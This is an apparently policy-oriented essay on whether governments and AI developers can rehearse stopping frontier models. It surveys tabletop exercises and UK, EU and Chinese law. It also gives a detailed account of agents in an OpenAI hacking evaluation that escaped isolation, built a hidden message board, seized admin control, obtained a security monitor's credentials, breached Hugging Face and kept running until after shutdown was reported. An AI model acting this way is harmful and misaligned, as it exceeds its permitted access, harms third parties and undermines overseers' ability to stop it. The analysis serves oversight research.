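Government-run AI exercises have so far been tabletops, and those that included AI companies have focused on cybersecurity. CISA held two in 2024. Microsoft hosted the first in Virginia in June, and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing services to AI developers, hosted the second in San Francisco in September. The exercises helped shape the *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which CISA published in January 2025 to explain how companies can voluntarily share information about AI-related cyber incidents with the government and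 one another. The playbook may well help them make contact sooner after an incident, but it doesn't report how the participants performed, so outsiders cannot use it to judge whether any of them could have stopped a model.

The most informative published findings come from three sessions with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). RAND Europe developed the sessions with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute, and based them on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model from a state-funded developer, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable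 open-weight model with few safety restrictions.

Participants spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, because no one had agreed on a threshold beforehand. The earlier RAND study had identified the same gap. Participants also had no independent way to assess the model and had to rely on its developer's possibly biased account. Acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. The open-weight model then removed most of their leverage, but the organisers had designed the scenario to have that effect, so the result reflects the scenario more than the officials.

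Shamir and colleagues report that participants wanted escalation thresholds agreed in advance, independent technical expertise and a structured flow of information from developers. Demonstrating a shutdown beforehand would supply some of that information. Ministers deciding whether to restrict FlowGPT would have known how long it took to cut off one group of users and what else would stop working, without relying on the company's claims during the crisis.

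Other simulations have dealt more directly with loss of control, again from the government's side. *Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a scenario in which ambiguous intelligence pointed to a possible loss of control at a frontier laboratory, followed by signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure. Participants played US government departments and other parts of the national security system. RAND is running a series called "Day After AGI", in which participants simulate a meeting of the National Security Council's Principals Committee and recommend a US response to a crisis caused by frontier AI. These exercises can show whether officials would ask for a shutdown, and on what evidence, but the organisers would have to include the developer's duty engineers to learn what would happen next.

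Developers might also invite the emergency services. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Convenes Tabletop Exercise on AI Threats to Emergency Response* (2025) describes a January 2025 exercise that the advocacy group held with Fairfax County, Virginia, for public-safety leaders, federal officials and private-sector partners. Participants discussed how the use of AI could delay emergency responses or shut systems down for long periods. A developer planning a live exercise would need to ask the same people what happens to emergency calls when a model they depend on is shut down.

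## What do Britain, the European Union and China require or propose?

Britain has no law designed to let its government stop a frontier model, though a parliamentary committee wants one. The European Union can make a developer withdraw a model from the market, and China can suspend a public AI service, but neither legal power expressly requires anyone to rehearse a shutdown. EU and Chinese cybersecurity and data rules require some companies, including some AI developers and the cloud companies that host their models, to practise for emergencies. But those rules are about hacked systems and leaked data, so a company could comply without practising how to stop a model.

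### Britain's missing power to stop

The British government started with voluntary guidance. Its paper *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety*, published in October 2023 just before the AI summit at Bletchley Park, advised developers to prepare to return quickly to an earlier version of a model, or to withdraw the model, in the worst cases of misuse. It did not require them to practise withdrawing a model.

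Three years later, Britain still relies on developers' cooperation. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the day Newsom released California's plan, points out that the AI Security Institute is not a regulator. Developers do not have to give the institute new models before release, tell it about incidents, or act when its assessment of a model differs from theirs. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* had similarly complained in September that British regulators can neither test an AI system before release nor block it.

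The business committee produced its report in about five weeks. At the first hearing, it took evidence from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its announcement of the inquiry, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee then put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the evidence showed that each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether it has met it.

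The House of Commons committee's report lists ten gaps in British safeguards, two of which concern stopping a model: insufficient control over the training, containment and internal use of models before release, and a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, this regulator could require outside checks of developers' safety claims. It could also halt dangerous training runs and tests, hold back or ban a release, and order a company to switch off a service whose risks nobody can contain.

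These powers would cover training much more clearly than the AI Kill Switch Act does. But the society's summary doesn't mention exercises, so under a bill based on those powers alone, the regulator would have to decide whether to ask for them.

Some of the committee's other recommendations would give the regulator a reason to ask for shutdown exercises. If a developer claimed that it could cut off a dangerous model within ten minutes, an independent evaluator with "meaningful access" could ask for a demonstration. The evaluator would have to repeat the check after a material change in the safeguards, such as a new stop mechanism. A developer could avoid this scrutiny by making no claim about shutdown, unless the regulator told it which claims to make. The committee also wants mandatory reports of near misses. If near misses were eventually defined to include failed drills, the regulator would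 learn about broken stop mechanisms early, but companies might hold fewer drills.

Britain would also have trouble enforcing an order abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledges that most of the leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. A regulator could probably make a company suspend its service to British customers, but pausing a training run in Texas would depend on the company's cooperation or American help. A regional demonstration might therefore be the most useful to a British regulator. The developer would withdraw a model from British users for an hour and show that none of them could still reach it through a cloud partner. This would not address open-weight models, which the committee treats separately as releases that nobody can reverse.

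Prime Minister Andy Burnham discussed AI safety on November 30 before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister. His remarks were not a formal reply to the report, but Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, wrote in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026) that the report had set out many of the principles Burnham adopted.

Burnham called for an international agreement on four "guardrails". The first, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, is that AI does what people want, "and we can tell when it is going wrong and step in". Another is that independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. These two guardrails could support a requirement to demonstrate a shutdown, but so far they are only principles. The AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed international standards before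 the next G20 meeting in Miami. The standards could specify how quickly a developer must be able to step in and how often it must prove that it can.

Burnham hopes to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The business committee had warned ministers not to let international negotiations delay safeguards at home. For now, Burnham is continuing the voluntary approach. He has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluations.

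### Sobel's data-centre amendment

Earlier in 2026, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, who chairs the Joint Committee on Human Rights, proposed a more direct power for ministers. He sought to add a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's cybersecurity rules for essential services. According to *Alex Sobel's amendment*, a copy of the text hosted by the campaign group ControlAI, the clause would allow regulations to give the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" in "an AI security or operational emergency". The minister could then order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems that those centres use or deploy.

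ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says that the group worked with Sobel on the proposal and that more than ten MPs from several parties supported it. Computer Weekly reported that Sobel intended the proposal for catastrophic risks to people's lives, essential services or national security.

An order to a data centre, like SB 1047's rule for cluster operators, would not depend on the developer's own stop command. Turning off the machines would end all training, internal use and public inference on them. It would also cut off every other customer in the building, and copies of the model elsewhere would keep running. Shutting down only the AI system would be less disruptive, but the operator may not know which of its thousands of computing jobs belong to a particular model. The developer would have to tell the operator, ideally before an emergency, and a joint exercise would show whether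 the two companies could identify the right machines in time.

The clause stated that regulations "may" confer the power, so a minister would have had to make those regulations before anyone could issue an order.

The House of Commons debated the Bill on June 16 and voted on three amendments, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. It rejected, by 255 votes to 77, an amendment calling for a strategy to reduce dependence on foreign technology. The Bill then went to the House of Lords. By mid-November, Sobel's campaign had not produced a power to stop AI systems, and the business committee still listed the lack of one among its ten gaps.

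The Bill might give ministers some of what Sobel wanted even without his clause. As introduced, it would let the Secretary of State direct regulated organisations, including large data centres, to take action for national security reasons. A minister could try to use that power against a data centre running a dangerous model, though its operator might dispute whether the power covered a complete shutdown.

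The Bill's reporting rules could also affect what the government learns about failed shutdowns. Its definition of a data-centre incident includes events that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones has proposed removing those words, according to a list of amendments in the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. An operator whose emergency shutdown failed without causing damage might have to report the failure under the existing wording, but probably not under her amendment.

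Britain currently imposes none of the five shutdown duties specifically on frontier developers. Sobel's clause would have added the obedience duty for data centres and the AI systems in them. The business committee's plan would also add the obedience duty, and it could add the demonstration duty if the regulator treated a company's ability to stop its models as a safety claim that needs checking.

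### The EU's stop button for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, mentions a stop button mostly for products built with AI, not for the models behind them. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses creditworthiness or controls safety equipment. Once the rules for these systems apply, providers will have to design them so that the people overseeing them can intervene or interrupt them, where appropriate and proportionate, through a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state".

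The system must stop in a safe state because an abrupt stop can be dangerous. For example, a robot arm could drop what it is holding, or a program halfway through updating medical records could leave half of them wrong.

But this button stops only one customer's system. If an employer halts a recruitment tool built on a frontier model, the model remains available to everyone else. Article 14 does not require the model's developer to be able to end a training run or cut off all the model's users. The article applies to the developer only if it also provides a high-risk system.

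The Act is stricter than SB 1047 about testing the stop button. Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk systems before putting them on the market, to ensure that they meet all the Act's technical requirements for such systems, including human oversight. A provider that had never tried its button would therefore struggle to show that it had complied.

That would still be a product test rather than a rehearsal, because it would show that the button works but not that a night-shift supervisor knows when to press it. The Act separately requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A drill would be a good form of training, but the organisation may choose another. Many providers are also allowed to assess their own compliance, so an outsider will not always see the button work.

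The EU will require that high-risk AI systems can be shut down and that this capability is tested. The test is a demonstration only where an outside body assesses the system.

### The EU's power to withdraw a model

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers train. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold, poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The provider must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattacks. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but do not include a stop button or a shutdown exercise. A regulator could argue that a company that cannot switch off its model has not adequately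 reduced the risk of losing control of it, but the Act leaves this open to interpretation.

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that ignores the request faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers in August 2026.

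All three measures apply to models on the market, so they would probably not let the Commission halt a first training run or make a company stop using an unreleased model internally. The FRONTIER Act would cover both cases and allow immediate provisional orders, which Article 93 does not provide for. Article 93 is better suited to removing an unsafe product than to stopping an agent spreading from server to server.

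The procedure could, however, lead indirectly to a mandatory drill. Before requesting a measure, the Commission's AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding. For example, a developer hoping to avoid a withdrawal might offer to test its shutdown procedure every quarter, and the Commission could then hold it to that offer. The commitment would bind only that developer, and only after something had alarmed the Commission.

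### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a detailed way to show that they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

Under that chapter, signatories promise to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must take suitable measures, which may include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. This commitment is broader than the Commission's power because it covers development and internal use. But the company judges the risks itself, using criteria it has largely written.

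Signatories to the Code must always assess four risks, one of which is loss of control. The Code's description of this risk includes people losing the ability to reliably shut down a model, so a signatory has to consider whether its model might resist being switched off. It could test this on an isolated copy, as with the tests proposed in California, without checking whether its staff can stop every copy in use.

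The commitment on serious incidents is mostly about reporting. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| Type of incident | First report due after the company learns of its model's involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
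| Other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company must also describe what it has done, or plans to do, in response. It must send updates at least every four weeks while the incident continues, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The AI Office could learn from these reports if a company was slow to stop a model, but the commitment does not require the company to practise beforehand or to contain the model within a set time.

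The Code's security provisions come closer to a rehearsal, because they call for simulated attacks on a company's defences and a team that can respond quickly to breaches. If the simulated attackers reached the servers that hold a model's weights, the defenders might have to isolate those servers, which would give them practice at part of a shutdown. A company could also add full shutdown exercises to the safety framework that the Code requires it to write and follow, though it doesn't have to.

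For frontier models, the AI Act requires companies to obey orders, but only for models on the market. The Code requires companies to plan for a model's possible withdrawal, but does not expressly require them to demonstrate or rehearse it.

EU cybersecurity law requires regular tests from some companies that host frontier AI models. Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690, which sets detailed rules under the NIS2 cybersecurity directive, covers cloud and data-centre providers, among others. They must test their incident-response procedures "at planned intervals", as well as their plans for keeping services running and recovering from disasters. Each company has some freedom to choose the interval and the scenario. A cloud company could use a test to practise isolating a customer's runaway model, but it could also comply by practising for ransomware every time.

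### China's emergency drills

China's Cybersecurity Law, which took effect in 2017, requires all "network operators" to have emergency plans for security incidents. The term covers anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services through one, so it includes AI developers. Only operators of "critical information infrastructure", in fields such as energy, finance, transport and public communications, must also hold regular drills. Government departments decide which companies' systems count as critical. An AI developer does not qualify simply because its model is powerful, though the authorities could designate some of its systems.

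A second rule probably covers more of the large AI companies. The Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since January 2025, require companies that handle "important data" or the personal information of more than 10 million people to appoint a body whose tasks include organising regular emergency drills. A company with a popular chatbot can easily pass the 10 million threshold, but a laboratory that publishes its models' weights and has few users of its own might not, even if its models are just as capable.

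The drills must prepare a company for data-security incidents, such as leaks, tampering or theft. A developer could comply by practising its response to a leak of users' conversations. Some of that practice would also help in a shutdown, because staff would have to reach the people in charge at night and might have to take a service offline. But it would not test whether the company could halt a training run or find every copy of an agent.

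China's rules for AI services let regulators suspend a service but do not expressly mention drills. Under the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023), a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also restrict or cut off users who break the law with the service. If a provider refuses to correct a violation, or the violation is serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. Providers therefore need a way to control inference and access. The measures apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do not let regulators stop training or purely internal use.

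Under its 2017 national plan for cybersecurity incidents, China also requires provinces and central departments to hold at least one exercise a year and report on it. A recommended national standard, GB/T 38645-2020, gives organisations guidance on planning and running cybersecurity exercises. Zhang and colleagues' proposal to replay AI incidents as tabletop exercises would add a new scenario to this established practice.

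Of the five duties, China imposes rehearsal and obedience. Many large AI companies must hold rehearsals, but for data and cybersecurity incidents. Providers of public generative AI services must suspend those services if regulators order it. They therefore need a limited shutdown capability, but the rules do not expressly require them to demonstrate it.

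## What have developers promised to rehearse, and what did the stoppages of 2026 show?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised in writing to run emergency exercises, but both have since weakened those promises. OpenAI lowered the priority of its safety drills in April 2025, and Anthropic's current policy no longer lists exercises among its governance commitments. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI had to stop its own agents in real incidents, and the delay came at a different stage each time. In June, staff noticed a problem but let the agents continue. In July, staff took more than a week to notice an intrusion and several more days to find every running copy of the model mainly responsible.

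### OpenAI's yearly drills

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), a policy on catastrophic risks, made the more specific promise. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group would call for safety drills "at a recommended minimum yearly basis", and its Preparedness team would manage them. The drills were meant to build "muscle memory" for fast-moving emergencies, so that staff would know the right default response. OpenAI also wanted to find out whether staff would still respond that way despite commercial pressure and the company's own culture.

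This gave the company considerable discretion. The framework only recommended holding drills yearly, and drills went through its usual decision process, in which the group's chair makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides and the board can overrule that decision. The chief executive could therefore have turned a drill down. A drill also did not have to involve stopping a model, so a tabletop exercise would have been enough.

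In its own summary of the framework, OpenAI said more firmly that the team "will conduct regular safety drills". The blogger thezvi quoted that line in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and went further, proposing that each group that had to approve a risky decision get a "big red button" to halt things at once until the company had time to consider the matter properly.

The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among its changes. OpenAI said it was shifting its attention to "a more durable approach" of continuously attacking its own safeguards and assessing how well they work. This has some merit, because safeguards change often and a yearly drill would miss most of the changes. But red-teaming doesn't show what staff do after a safeguard has broken, as a drill would. The 2025 version kept a fast-track process for urgent risks,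 so OpenAI still had an emergency procedure but put less emphasis on practising it.

OpenAI still describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. In May 2026 it added a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet specific legal obligations. Its section on critical safety incidents has headings for detection and triage; investigation, mitigation and response; and external reporting. A drill could fit under any of these, but no heading is devoted to drills. SB 53 would make a clear promise in this document binding.

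### Anthropic's readiness exercises

Anthropic's promise was closer to a shutdown exercise. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, committed the company to writing internal procedures for three kinds of incident:

- pausing training because a model has reached a dangerous level of capability;
- responding to a security incident involving model weights;
- responding to severe weaknesses in a deployed model, if necessary by restricting access to it.

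The policy then added, "We will run exercises to ensure our readiness for incident scenarios." It did not say how often, or whether the exercises would stop any real systems. An outside reviewer was due to check about once a year whether Anthropic had kept its main procedural commitments. Anthropic had not settled which commitments the reviewer would check, but they might have included this one.

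Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from July 8, lists eight governance measures, including a designated officer, channels for reporting noncompliance and a yearly outside review, but no exercises. The promise to hold exercises was probably dropped in February 2026, because the changelog describes that month's version as a comprehensive rewrite and the entries for later versions don't mention exercises. Anthropic may still hold them under internal procedures, but this section of the policy no longer commits it to doing so.

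Anthropic has also made its promises to pause more conditional. Under its 2025 policy, it would pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed stronger security than the company had in place. In the 2026 policy, Anthropic promises delays only in certain competitive situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no rival will soon match its most capable model. Otherwise, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the least careful ones set the pace. This argument concerns pauses long enough to lose ground to competitors, so it gives little reason to avoid a ten-minute practice halt.

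Neither company promised to publish the dates or results of its drills, so it is hard to tell whether either held the drills it promised. OpenAI could have used the word "deprioritize" whether it had held several drills or none. The clearest public evidence of AI companies taking part in exercises is still CISA's two cybersecurity tabletops of 2024.

### Promises to stop

Other developers have promised to stop in certain circumstances, which is different from promising to practise stopping. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the published safety policies of 12 companies. It found that nine set conditions for halting deployment plans and eight for halting development plans.

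| Conditions in the policy | Companies |
|---|---|
| Halting both deployment and development plans | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42, Microsoft |
| Halting deployment plans only | Naver, Amazon, xAI |
| Halting development plans only | Magic, NVIDIA |
| Neither | Cohere |

Meta's policy commits it to stop development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk that the company cannot reduce. According to METR's comparison, xAI had conditions for halting a deployment but not for halting development. The comparison predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy.

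Most of these commitments concern planned decisions, in which a company tests a model, finds a dangerous capability and decides not to go ahead until it has better safeguards. Managers can take days to decide, and if the model is not yet in use, nobody has to switch anything off. An emergency stop requires a much faster decision and a shutdown command that works. METR identified nine elements that the policies share, from capability thresholds to procedures for updating the policy, but emergency exercises are not among them.

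### The warnings OpenAI noticed in May and June

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models began with a routine evaluation. OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. Two models took part in the intrusion, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI used only internally, and the research model did most of the damage.

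OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 includes a timeline, with many events timed to the minute. Readers can use it to divide each delay roughly into time spent noticing, deciding and stopping.

| Episode | Event to detection | Detection to decision | Decision to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of an internal service, June 26 | About a day at most | Staff advised against a stop on June 27 | None until July 5, after the service had crashed |
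| Agents break into Hugging Face, from July 11 | About eight days, and then through an alert about other activity | Not published | Not published; stops began 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert |
| OpenAI shuts down the research model and related models, after July 20 | Link to Hugging Face found on July 20 | Not published | Shutdown reported on July 23; further stops on July 25 and 29 |

The first missed chance to stop the agents came in May. Agents had started leaving notes for one another on an internal service that supplied software packages, and by May 26 some were using the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw both an agent using this improvised message board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say in its account that anyone ordered a stop.

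On June 26, agents gained administrator control of the same service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

That was a failure to decide, since the monitoring had worked and the responders understood much of what they saw. They may well have expected agents to hack during a hacking test. OpenAI does not explain their reasoning, so it is unclear whether the responders lacked the authority to end the run, worried about losing the results or judged the risk to be low. A drill based on this alert could have shown which explanation was right.

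The agents carried on for another week. Their heavy use of the service crashed it late on July 4, and staff restoring it on July 5 found that somebody had taken it over. They took it offline that day and had a rebuilt version running by 01:16 UTC on July 6, about five and a half hours after opening a security incident. OpenAI's engineers worked quickly once the company treated the problem as an incident, but the problem got their attention because of the crash, which came eight days after the alert.

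The delay may also have affected the research model. OpenAI says it trained the model while the message board and the unintended internet access were available. In one of the training runs behind the model, attempts to probe systems outside the task became more common as training went on, and some earned a reward. Stopping the affected work in May or June might therefore have kept the model from learning some of this behavior, though nobody can test that now.

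### Restarting too soon

Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7. By six minutes past midnight UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again.

OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about, but the agents found others. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about it or understand its significance. Somani and colleagues had this kind of failure in mind when they recommended practising escalation. Gruetzemacher's advice to neutralise a threat before lifting restrictions also applies, because OpenAI had repaired the service without establishing why the agents kept attacking it.

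An exercise that ended on July 6 would have looked like a success, because by then the compromised service was offline and a replacement was working. It was harder to decide whether the evaluations could safely restart and who had to agree to that.

### The July intrusion

On July 11, agents extracted confidential information from Hugging Face's production systems and then began running their own commands there. By July 13 they had run commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

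Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. On July 16 it announced that it had been attacked. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its data, and did not yet know that its own agents were the attackers.

On July 19, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert that agents in later test runs were attacking the company's own research systems. The next day, investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Hugging Face replied that it had already done so, and OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) announced this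 on July 21.

Most of the delay in this episode was therefore in detecting the attack. The alert came more than eight days after the first theft of data from Hugging Face's servers, and it did not concern Hugging Face. If the agents had not gone on to attack OpenAI's own systems, the company might have learned of its role only from Hugging Face's investigation, which had found traces of OpenAI's network.

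The response on July 19 was faster but still slow compared with the agents. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, three minutes after one agent had solved its assigned task. In the five and a half hours after the alert, agents read 956 stored secrets and took full control of one of the underlying machines. The secrets included credentials for the sensors of the security tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI doesn't say that the agents interfered with the tool, but a stop procedure that relies on such a tool is less dependable once agents hold the tool's credentials.

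OpenAI does not separately report when it decided to stop, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the five and a half hours was spent working out what was happening, getting approval or finding the right command. A simple exercise log would record how long each step took.

OpenAI found that the longer a model worked on a task, the more likely it was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. A slow stop therefore makes an agent more likely to attempt damage, as well as giving it more time to do it.

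Anthropic and Meta later said that their models, like OpenAI's, had hacked real systems during tests before release, according to Axios. Anthropic disclosed its incidents on July 30, at least three months after the earliest one, which Anadolu Agency dates to April. These dates do not show when Anthropic's staff first noticed the incidents or how quickly they stopped anything.

### Finding every copy

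Once OpenAI knew what its agents had done, it had to shut down the research model. This took longer than stopping the evaluation.

Early on July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the parts of the service they used as a message board. By the end of the day, they had blocked all ExploitGym runs. On July 23, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and those derived from it. On July 29, it found and shut down another saved version from the same family that was still receiving a little traffic.

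OpenAI does not explain how the stop of July 25 fits with the report of July 23. If the first shutdown had been complete, nothing should have been left to stop two days later. Staff may have meant different things by "all workloads", or their list may have been missing some jobs. Either way, OpenAI believed for several days that it had stopped a group of models when at least one of them was still in use.

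Only a small number of OpenAI's employees used this model, all the copies OpenAI describes were inside the company, and the whole organisation was by then paying attention. It still took nine days from the July 20 discovery to shut down the last copy mentioned in the report. A commercial model with millions of users, running in several cloud companies' data centres, would probably be harder to account for, although better records might exist for a product that customers pay for.

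An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would usually extend to modified versions of a model. OpenAI's experience suggests that a company could unintentionally fail to comply because it did not know what it was running. Asking staff to list all of a model's copies and derivatives would itself be a useful exercise, and it would not interrupt anyone's work.

### How far to trust the account

Almost everything known about the decisions comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, published a 91-page independent analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. But according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to 13. Those dates include the break-in at Hugging Face but not the advice of June 27, the response of July 19 or the search for remaining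 copies. Fortune also reports that the analysis focuses on how the agents worked together.

The security company CrowdStrike helped validate OpenAI's key findings, but it worked for OpenAI's outside lawyers. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the June decision, which is embarrassing and might never have been discovered by outsiders. It also concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". But an outside investigator could have asked the on-call staff why they let the run continue, and their answer is the most useful missing evidence for anyone designing an exercise.

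### The August pauses

OpenAI's later stoppages were larger and less urgent. On August 18, in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company described several of them:

- Immediately after the incident, it paused inference on its research clusters for frontier-model runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access.
- For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well.
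- It put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it conducted smaller runs and checked its safeguards.
- It kept many jobs involving Astra, its next major model, paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

The first of these is the closest to an emergency stop. OpenAI had to identify the jobs that could execute code or reach the internet, halt them, and decide case by case which could resume. The post does not include how long the halt took or whether staff missed any jobs, so it lacks the evidence a timed exercise would provide.

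The two-week pause shows that OpenAI can interrupt training for its most valuable products and is sometimes willing to. Its willingness had been in doubt, since the company wrote in 2023 that it wanted drills partly to see how it would behave under business pressure. The company says the new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure. However, it accepted this disruption after a public scandal and had weeks to think about it. The June decision is better evidence of what happens on an ordinary day, when stopping would spoil an experiment and nobody outside the company is watching.

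The hold on the largest run is even weaker evidence about shutdown, because the run had not started. OpenAI let it go ahead on August 28, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. A delayed start tests a company's willingness to wait and its approval process, but it does not show that engineers could halt tens of thousands of chips mid-run.

The June export-control block on new Anthropic models is little help on that question either, because it did not depend on the company noticing anything wrong and it concerned access to models Anthropic had already trained.

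### OpenAI's new rule for pausing

OpenAI now expects its safety, security and research teams to pause any activity that triggers its most serious alerts unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company's expanded monitoring system, which examines what models do and, where available, their written reasoning, pages these teams at any hour. For worrying activity in general, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system detects it.

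This rule would probably have stopped the ExploitGym run of late June, provided that the system gave the alert its highest priority. The responders had confirmed that the activity was real, so they could not have called it a false alarm. The rule also makes stopping somewhat easier socially, because an engineer who halts an expensive run can cite the rule instead of defending a personal judgment. But staff who have to pause for every doubtful alert may start to find reasons to call alerts false, especially if most of them are.

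OpenAI claims that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but the company made this estimate after it knew what to look for. The estimate also addresses only how soon the team would have noticed. The company already had an alert in June, and a second one might have led to the same advice.

OpenAI also plans to specify who may pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, and which kinds of behaviour staff must escalate. It is building a tool to find and halt evaluations across the company by type of job, agent or task, and a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody responds to the alert. These were still in development in August, so the company had run its July evaluations without the company-wide stop tool that it now considers necessary.

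The plan includes continuous automated attacks on OpenAI's defences and regular checks that its detectors work. OpenAI preferred this approach to drills in 2025, and it should find technical faults sooner than a yearly exercise would. But the new incident protocol covers only escalation triggers, the escalation process, team responsibilities and decision rights, not rehearsals. OpenAI could easily rehearse the 30-minute rule by sending staff a realistic alert without warning and recording whether and how quickly they pause the run.

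## What would a required exercise involve in practice?

If a law required only an annual shutdown exercise, a company could warn its staff, stop an idle system at a quiet time and record a success. A more useful exercise would start with a warning sign that staff didn't expect and end only after the company had fixed whatever went wrong and tried again. No proposal so far sets out those steps. Halting even a very large training run for practice might cost about half a million dollars in computing. It is harder to practise on a public model without hurting the customers who depend on it.

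### One exercise from start to finish

A hypothetical developer has four things to stop: a training run on 100,000 accelerators (the specialised chips that train and run models), a public model, several thousand internal agents built on an unreleased version, and a copy of the public model that a cloud partner hosts.

The company first decides what the exercise will stop. It needs a list of every copy, derivative and job, naming someone who can stop each one. A rule should specify which kinds of system a company must cover over a year or two, or companies will keep choosing the easy ones. The AI Kill Switch Act's four actions probably don't cover a first training run. The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers cover training, public models and internal use, but they concern what an official may order, not what a company must practise. The protocols in California's plan would reportedly cover training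 runs and agents, though perhaps not all internal use.

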